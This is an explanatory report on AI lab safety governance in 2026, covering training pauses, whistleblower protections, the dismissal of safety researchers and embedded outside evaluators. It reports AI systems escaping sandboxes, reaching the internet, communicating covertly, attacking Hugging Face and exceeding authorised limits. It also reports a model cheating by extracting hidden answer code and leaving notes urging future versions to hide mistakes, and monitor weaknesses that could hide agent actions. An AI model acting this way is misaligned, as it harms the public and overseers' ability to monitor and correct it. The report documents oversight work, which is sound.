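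On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave this and the attack on Hugging Face as the company's reasons for strengthening its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework. Ten days later, OpenAI restarted its largest training run. In early September, it formally designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical and began to release it, still without a new framework.

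According to Not For Private Gain's interpretation of the framework, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra once it judged the model Critical. OpenAI can answer that it paused some of the work and added protections, including isolated test environments, limits on network access, encryption of the model weights and extra monitoring. These measures are sensible, and more useful than a policy document alone would have been.

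The objection is that OpenAI chose the measures while deciding whether they were enough. If it had written a standard in 2025, such as requiring Astra's containment to survive a month of attacks by other AI agents, Astra could have failed. A company that is already preparing to release a model is much less likely to write a standard that the model would fail.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the revised framework yet.

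### The pauses of summer 2026

Laboratories did stop some work that summer. The companies made these decisions themselves, and it isn't clear which person or committee was responsible. Reinforcement learning, which appears several times in the table, is training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Company and date | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long | Written rule or incident? |
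|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early August | Astra approached the Critical level | Some training and testing of Astra | Unclear | Mostly a rule |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and concern about Astra | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | Two weeks | Both |
| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until August 28 | Both |
| Anthropic, summer (disclosed August 31) | Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks | Incident |
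| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Incident |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | The model's planned October release | No new date known | Test results, with no known rule |

The first case most clearly shows a written rule having an effect, and Not For Private Gain accepts it as evidence that the Preparedness Framework still influences OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported the halt to the company's largest planned run. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

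OpenAI used the September pause to test its defences. It had teams of AI agents try to escape their closed environments, and they succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with each other. They exploited configuration mistakes and previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI fixed the problems and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut agents down. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

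OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a competitor that wanted to match the pause couldn't have known from OpenAI's announcements that it was over. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on firms being able to see what their rivals are doing, so a pause whose end isn't announced does little to encourage others to pause.

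OpenAI also judged for itself when its defences were good enough. On October 22 METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed its systems earlier in the year, reported several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the two organisations haven't verified this.

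The summer's pauses count against the claim that a laboratory can't survive stopping alone, but they are little evidence about whether one could survive an open-ended pause. OpenAI halted training of its best models for 11 days without waiting for anyone else, and Anthropic interrupted some of its training for weeks. Both were fixing particular faults in their own security, which they had to do anyway, and could reasonably expect to finish soon. The 2023 pledge would have required Anthropic to wait for as long as it took to make a model safe, which might have been years if nobody knew how. No laboratory has yet tried a pause of that kind.

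These pauses also did not require the preparation that Arnold thinks a long halt needs. A company can find 11 days of other work for its researchers, and testing the defences provided plenty of it. A pause with no clear end would test whether the staff accepted it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project with good values that came close to building AGI first. It suggested this might apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

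The promise is hard to apply because OpenAI would have to decide that a rival was both ahead and careful enough, and its researchers and investors would have strong reasons to disagree. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety. This could protect them from shareholders' complaints, but only if helping a competitor counts as a safety decision. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise and to explain what it has done to prepare. Naming who decides whether a rival qualifies would be a useful first step.

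Google DeepMind also says that how far it follows its Frontier Safety Framework may depend on whether other companies adopt similar protections. In the September 2025 version, it commits to reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. The commitment extends to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research, which is more internal use than OpenAI's newer framework covers.

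These conditions could easily reinforce each other. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system with weaker ones. Anthropic must match its rivals' strongest protections if all of them have good ones, but needn't delay if one of them doesn't. These rules give each company some reason to stay careful if they all start out that way, but one careless company gives the rest an excuse to be careless too. The rules don't include a way for companies to return to restraint once they are racing.

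Some people inside the laboratories want them to slow down together. Employees have written a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei published an essay with a similar title in September. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company sees such pacing as pointless unless the whole industry takes part. The letter is still relevant to a laboratory acting alone, because Arnold's main worry was that staff would resist a pause. If many of a company's researchers have publicly asked for slower progress, its managers will find it harder to cite staff resistance as a reason not to pause.

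### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring laboratories to produce a safety case before they continue frontier training. This would move the main check from release to training, early enough to cover internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry suggest what such a safety case would contain. For a model that a company relies on heavily and gives access to important systems, the developer should make a strong argument that the model won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The argument could rest on any of these:

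- Tests show that the model isn't capable of serious sabotage without someone noticing.
- The company restricts what the model can reach, reviews the code it writes and monitors its behaviour.
- Evidence about the model's character suggests that it wouldn't deceive or sabotage people even if it could.

The first of these gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic recommends much stricter standards for models that can automate research. The company should assume that a model may have manipulated the evidence about its own safety, and the company's controls should work even against its chief executive.

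A developer can't test a model before training it, so a safety case for training has to include a forecast of the model's capabilities. One way to handle this is to divide training into stages and require a new safety case before each. If the model turns out to be more capable than predicted, the old safety case no longer applies and training stops until the developer has a better one.

OpenAI's September pause shows both the value of the idea and its main weakness. If OpenAI had written a safety case at the start of that month, it would presumably have argued that its closed environments could contain the model. That argument might have looked convincing, but the escape on September 20 and the tests that followed showed that the containment was inadequate. A safety case is therefore worth much more if someone has first tried hard to prove its assumptions wrong.

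Developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own safety cases. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which laboratories must make safety cases and whether those cases are good enough. If OpenAI judged its own safety cases, its proposal would leave the decision with the managers who could already overrule the Safety Advisory Group. If an outside body could reject any laboratory's safety case, a company that stopped training could expect its rivals to face the same test. That would largely remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge.

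## Protection for employees who raise concerns

An outside body that judges safety cases needs to know whether a company's evidence is accurate, and often only the company's employees can tell it. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Sam Altman in which twenty House Democrats repeated this account.

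### Why ordinary whistleblower law may not help

The two employees were worried about internal tests, which customers, regulators and rivals couldn't see. An employee whose managers reject such a warning can drop the matter or risk their job by taking it to someone else.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general statute protects employees who report suspected violations to the government or a superior. Unlike New York's statute, it doesn't protect employees who report dangers that break no law. An engineer who thinks a sandbox is too weak to contain its agents may have no violation to report, because no statute specifies how strong a sandbox has to be.

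To convince an outsider, the engineer might also have to show them confidential activity logs or technical documents, which could help a thief or a rival. And the engineer could be wrong, since it's hard to prove in advance that a new system will cause harm.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

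The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in Vox that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left OpenAI, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take their equity.

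OpenAI reversed the policy within days. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the obligation was mutual. Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) quotes the company's apology and its statement that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat could still work, because people who stayed silent never found out whether OpenAI would carry it out.

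The reversal also did nothing for employees still at the company. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI trying to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading laboratories, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and asked companies to adopt four principles.

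| Principle | Has any company adopted it? |
|---|---|
| Don't use agreements to stop people criticising the company over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay | Largely, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | In part, since California now requires an internal channel |
| Support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | OpenAI claims to, but former employees dispute this |
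| Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | Apparently not |

In October 2024, Anthropic added its version of the first principle to its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause existed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed, and a mistaken employee could do a lot of damage. But if the second principle worked well, staff would rarely need the fourth, since an independent body could examine the confidential evidence without publishing it. No laboratory appears to offer an anonymous channel to such a body.

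OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index found that OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, though others may have done so since. Publishing the policy lets employees and outsiders compare it with what the company does. A published policy has limited value if the company can use another rule, such as one on sensitive information, to dismiss an employee who raises a concern.

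### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, extends whistleblower protection to some dangers that are legal. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. "Large" frontier developers also have annual revenue above $500 million. This table summarises the whistleblower clauses, using the text published by FindLaw (2026).

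| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What may they report? | A "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's duties on transparency and reporting |
| How sure must they be? | They need reasonable cause to believe it |
| Whom may they tell? | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
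| Is there an anonymous channel? | Large developers must provide one, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone whom the report accuses |
| How do employees learn of their rights? | The company must display a notice at all times or send one to each covered employee every year |
| What can a court do? | Order the company to stop retaliating, even before a full trial, and award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins |

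The law also bans contracts and policies that prevent these reports. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one couldn't lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general.

A catastrophic risk, under the definitions that FindLaw reproduces, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

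- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had reported in June 2026 that agents were passing messages between sandboxes. These clauses cover the danger of AI escaping control, but to be protected, the engineer would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither, as far as anyone has reported. The engineer could have used the anonymous channel, which requires only good faith. But as the Institute for Law & AI points out, an employee who reports in good faith without reasonable cause may have no claim under these clauses if the company identifies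 and punishes them.

Reporting a breach of the law is easier, and any employee may do so under the general statute. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and prohibits large developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. An engineer who knew that OpenAI had published a false claim about its monitoring could tell the attorney general without having to estimate casualties. SB 53's other duties therefore protect whistleblowers indirectly, by making more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal.

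The rule on proof also helps employees. A dismissed employee has to show that their report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. When deciding on a temporary order, the court must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence.

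It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. The institute thinks the term could include much of a laboratory's staff, or only the part of its safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. The law doesn't cover outside evaluators or contractors, although laboratories often hire contractors to test models. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law, so an employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat to a large company than the fine. If a danger is serious but legal, the attorney general may have no clear power to act on a report of it.

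### Europe and the stalled federal bill

European law covers more people. According to Koivula and Koch, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. They can report within the company or to national authorities, and in some urgent cases they can go public. The option to go public is the closest the law comes to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter.

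Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive's protection against retaliation has explicitly covered these reports since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office also runs a confidential reporting tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the person within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and normally describes its follow-up within three months. But the protection applies to breaches of EU law, so it may not cover reports of a danger that the act doesn't regulate. An engineer employed in San Francisco would probably still have to rely on California's law.

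The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. They wouldn't have to expect 50 casualties to be protected. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) described federal proposals as "stalled" in January, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill since.

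### The dismissals of October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up.

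Korbak and Balesni had been trying to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Some new designs might let models reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni helped draft a proposal for laboratories to agree to avoid such designs, and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused, and within weeks the company was investigating a leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction republished by Hindustan Times, says that OpenAI's security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers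 had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. A week later, according to the reconstruction, the company summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs of the attack, so Korbak had a work reason to talk to him. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of being the leaker, which Greenblatt denies.

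The three say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. This table combines their public statements with the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave them | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing |
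| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she reported it within minutes |

OpenAI says that the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter describes. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem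 went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

Neither side seems to dispute that OpenAI inspected the phones, that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that the company hadn't approved the app for work. They disagree about whether any of the three shared confidential information, and OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Wang's case is the hardest to understand from OpenAI's account, because a spokeswoman said the company had no problem with her access to the email itself.

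There is reason to doubt that OpenAI simply wanted to punish criticism. Nearly 400 of its employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Balesni had also written publicly that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone, and Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. But Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him specifically for his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor its models, and Balesni calls the stated grounds a pretext.

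Some observers trust OpenAI's account less because of its past dismissals. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right in any of these earlier cases, which don't prove anything about the later ones.

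### Would the law have protected them?

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, said soon after the dismissals that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. California law protects reports to the government or within the company. The researchers probably have no whistleblower claim if OpenAI dismissed them for what they told Greenblatt or METR.

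Their internal warnings might be protected, because a report to a superior can qualify under SB 53. Korbak says he had raised safety concerns for months, and as a safety researcher he was probably a covered employee. He would have to show that he had reported a specific danger of catastrophe, and a general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor might not be specific enough. If he could also show that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. None of the three appears to have sued. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to give its evidence to a court, which might settle more than further public statements would.

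California's lawsuit against OpenAI probably won't do this, because the claims described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) don't include retaliation.

### The case for confidentiality

A laboratory has good reasons to control what its staff share. The design of a more powerful model is valuable to competitors, and a leak could speed up the race or spread a dangerous method. Korbak and colleagues themselves write that the article in The Information undermined their attempt to get companies to limit designs that are harder to monitor.

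Theft is also a realistic threat. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026), based on a Reuters report, says that OpenAI's employees had warned for years that too many people could read internal documents. AI agents make the problem worse because they can search huge numbers of documents quickly. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by the company's leaders. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems.

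Disappearing messages make it hard for a company to check what an employee has shared. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they protect a conversation if someone steals the phone. But a company that has just had a leak could reasonably want records of its staff's conversations with a suspect. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is sceptical of OpenAI but accepts that it could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not explaining a justified dismissal.

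These arguments support limits on sharing, but they don't justify leaving staff to guess what the limits are. The researchers say that conduct OpenAI treated as normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is clearer. Under it, employees should share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, including model architectures. This rule might not have helped in the dispute at OpenAI, because the possible danger there came from an architecture. But an employee could at least describe the effect on safety, for example that a new model writes down much less of its reasoning, without explaining the design that causes it.

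### What happened after the dismissals

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to give outside evaluators the access it had promised, keep its models easy to monitor, support open discussion with outside safety researchers, and set written rules on how staff may work with these outside groups. OpenAI said that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI would have endorsed them whether or not it meant to follow them, and treats the written rules as an early test of whether it will.

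The researchers also said that their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals show the weakness of voluntary oversight, because a company can promise to share information with evaluators and then punish the people who share it. Turner has worked at a frontier laboratory, and Scorah and Koch help AI whistleblowers. OpenAI would answer that it approved of the sharing and punished only breaches of its rules. But without details of those breaches, employees can't easily tell approved sharing from a breach.

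On October 29 the twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by November 13, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors in November. Employees still can't speak freely to all of these assessors. If someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak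 to people it hasn't approved in advance. An employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing would still be safer going to the attorney general.

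## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The evaluator can watch a model during training, read internal records and question staff, so a problem can come to light without an employee risking their job. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in embedded evaluators. Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR broad access in October, and OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November.

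### What a test of a finished model misses

Laboratories had used outside testers for years before this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the testers' job as confirming the company's safety claims about its frontier models or adding evidence to them.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how outside evaluations usually worked. METR used an API to send requests to the model, which ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

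While testing how long a task Sol could complete, METR caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. But a finished model contains no record of how it learned to cheat. An embedded evaluator could search the training records for cases where cheating had earned a reward, and ask the engineers whether they had known.

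El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* notes that outside audits usually began when a model was finished and close to release, which left too little time to find misaligned behaviour or monitor risky internal use. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so a check just before release would have been too late.

METR gained access to the companies in stages. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more confidential information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had previously received. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could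 plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a few months later.

That report suggests that outsiders can reach useful conclusions without working inside the company. But an evaluator who works from documents and written answers depends on the company to choose the documents and to understand its own problems.

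### The pledges of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps:

1. Laboratories bring in embedded evaluators.
2. The industry coordinates how fast it advances.
3. Countries cooperate globally.

Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. The same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access" to its systems.

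A laboratory can take the first step alone because evaluators barely slow it down. The other two steps need agreement from rivals or governments, which would be easier to reach if evaluators were already in place. An evaluator who had seen a laboratory's training plans could confirm to its rivals that the laboratory was keeping to an agreed limit.

Six days after the essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on what would make such evaluations credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites supportive posts by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and asks for much more than any of the companies has since given. It says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. They should have the same access as its highly privileged staff, full editorial control,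 direct access to the board, and protection against retaliation, including lawsuits. It also says every laboratory should use several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree.

The letter's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who signed in a personal capacity. Evaluators would benefit from better access and safer funding, which is a reason to read the letter as an opening position in a negotiation. However, an outsider with nothing to gain would probably want most of its conditions too.

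### The dispute over editorial control

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. According to one of these people, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since evaluators see unreleased models and METR works with both companies. But judging a danger may require information that would also help a rival. For example, if a company has found a cheaper way to train models that also makes them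 harder to monitor, evaluators may have to mention the method to describe the risk honestly.

Anthropic answered that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

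OpenAI's recent dealings with METR don't fit this description well. In June, OpenAI required approval of the whole post about Sol. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test its monitoring of AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Both agreed to these terms and expected more transparency in future.

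The talks with Anthropic seem to have moved quickly. By October 8 the company had become more open, according to one of Reuters' sources. On October 14 METR publicly proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and say where the developer had limited their access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had always meant to give METR these terms or changed its mind under pressure.

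### Anthropic's evaluators

In September, Anthropic said that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. Faculty would test Anthropic's models, try to attack them and assess whether they behave as intended. Each side reportedly expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In October, the two sides were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

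METR's agreement is much more specific. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to account for its decisions but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. So it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and reasoning. The six people from METR have company computers, office space and tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customers' data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

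Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact |
| 3 (METR) | Like an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

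The redaction rule matters most when a finding is embarrassing. If METR found that Anthropic's monitoring missed 30 percent of simulated attacks by Anthropic's own models, Anthropic couldn't stop METR from publishing a report that called the monitoring weak. Anthropic could remove the figure if it fell into one of the narrow categories agreed in advance, such as information an attacker could use. METR could then tell readers that something was missing and that it thought the removal unjustified, as long as it didn't reveal the figure. Readers would know roughly how worried to be, but couldn't check METR's reasoning.

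*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that an information barrier separates the team from its colleagues at METR. The barrier protects Anthropic's secrets, since METR also works at OpenAI, but it makes it harder for any evaluator to know both companies well enough to notice that one lacks a safeguard the other has used for months.

### OpenAI's four assessors

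OpenAI announced its own agreements on November 16, the day California sued it over the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe the separate task OpenAI gave each organisation.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
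| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including any that OpenAI's own tests missed |
| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI uses in post-training, the later stage of training |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. It can question saved versions of the model from different points in training, study what the model did to earn rewards, and read the monitoring records. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

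Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

### How Apollo's pilot works

Apollo has published the most detail about its agreement. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, about 17 times the working time METR and Redwood had for their summer test of the monitoring. Apollo hasn't given a start date, but the pilot can't end before the middle of March 2027.

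The subject is subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against what its developers intend. OpenAI has already seen something close to it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* recalls that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will test four claims:

1. **Training didn't reward subversion.** Apollo can look for cases where a model earned a reward by, say, switching off a check on its work.
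2. **Determined testing doesn't provoke it.** Apollo will examine whether strong tests and simulated attacks can make a model misbehave. Its earlier research with OpenAI showed that models may act differently when they know they are in a test, so good behaviour is only weak evidence if the model has recognised the test.
3. **Models haven't attempted it during internal use.** The evidence here is what they did while working for OpenAI's own staff.
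4. **The reasoning behind it would be detectable.** A model that planned to deceive its developers would leave signs that OpenAI could find.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about reasoning. Suppose Apollo reads a random sample of 3,000 sessions of internal use and finds no subversion. If it would have recognised every case, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 contains any. If it would have recognised only half of the cases, the limit rises to one in 500, so a company that ran a million sessions a day could have up to 2,000 sessions with subversion daily and still pass this test. Apollo would therefore do better to search for suspicious sessions than to read a random sample, which requires access to the monitoring records and the behaviour that OpenAI's systems have already flagged.

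Apollo will get both, along with relevant code, training data, test results, records of rewards and access to some unreleased models. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, or that would create a security risk or expose its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

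Apollo will publish one report on training and another on testing, internal use and detection. In each, Apollo will explain its methods and list the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

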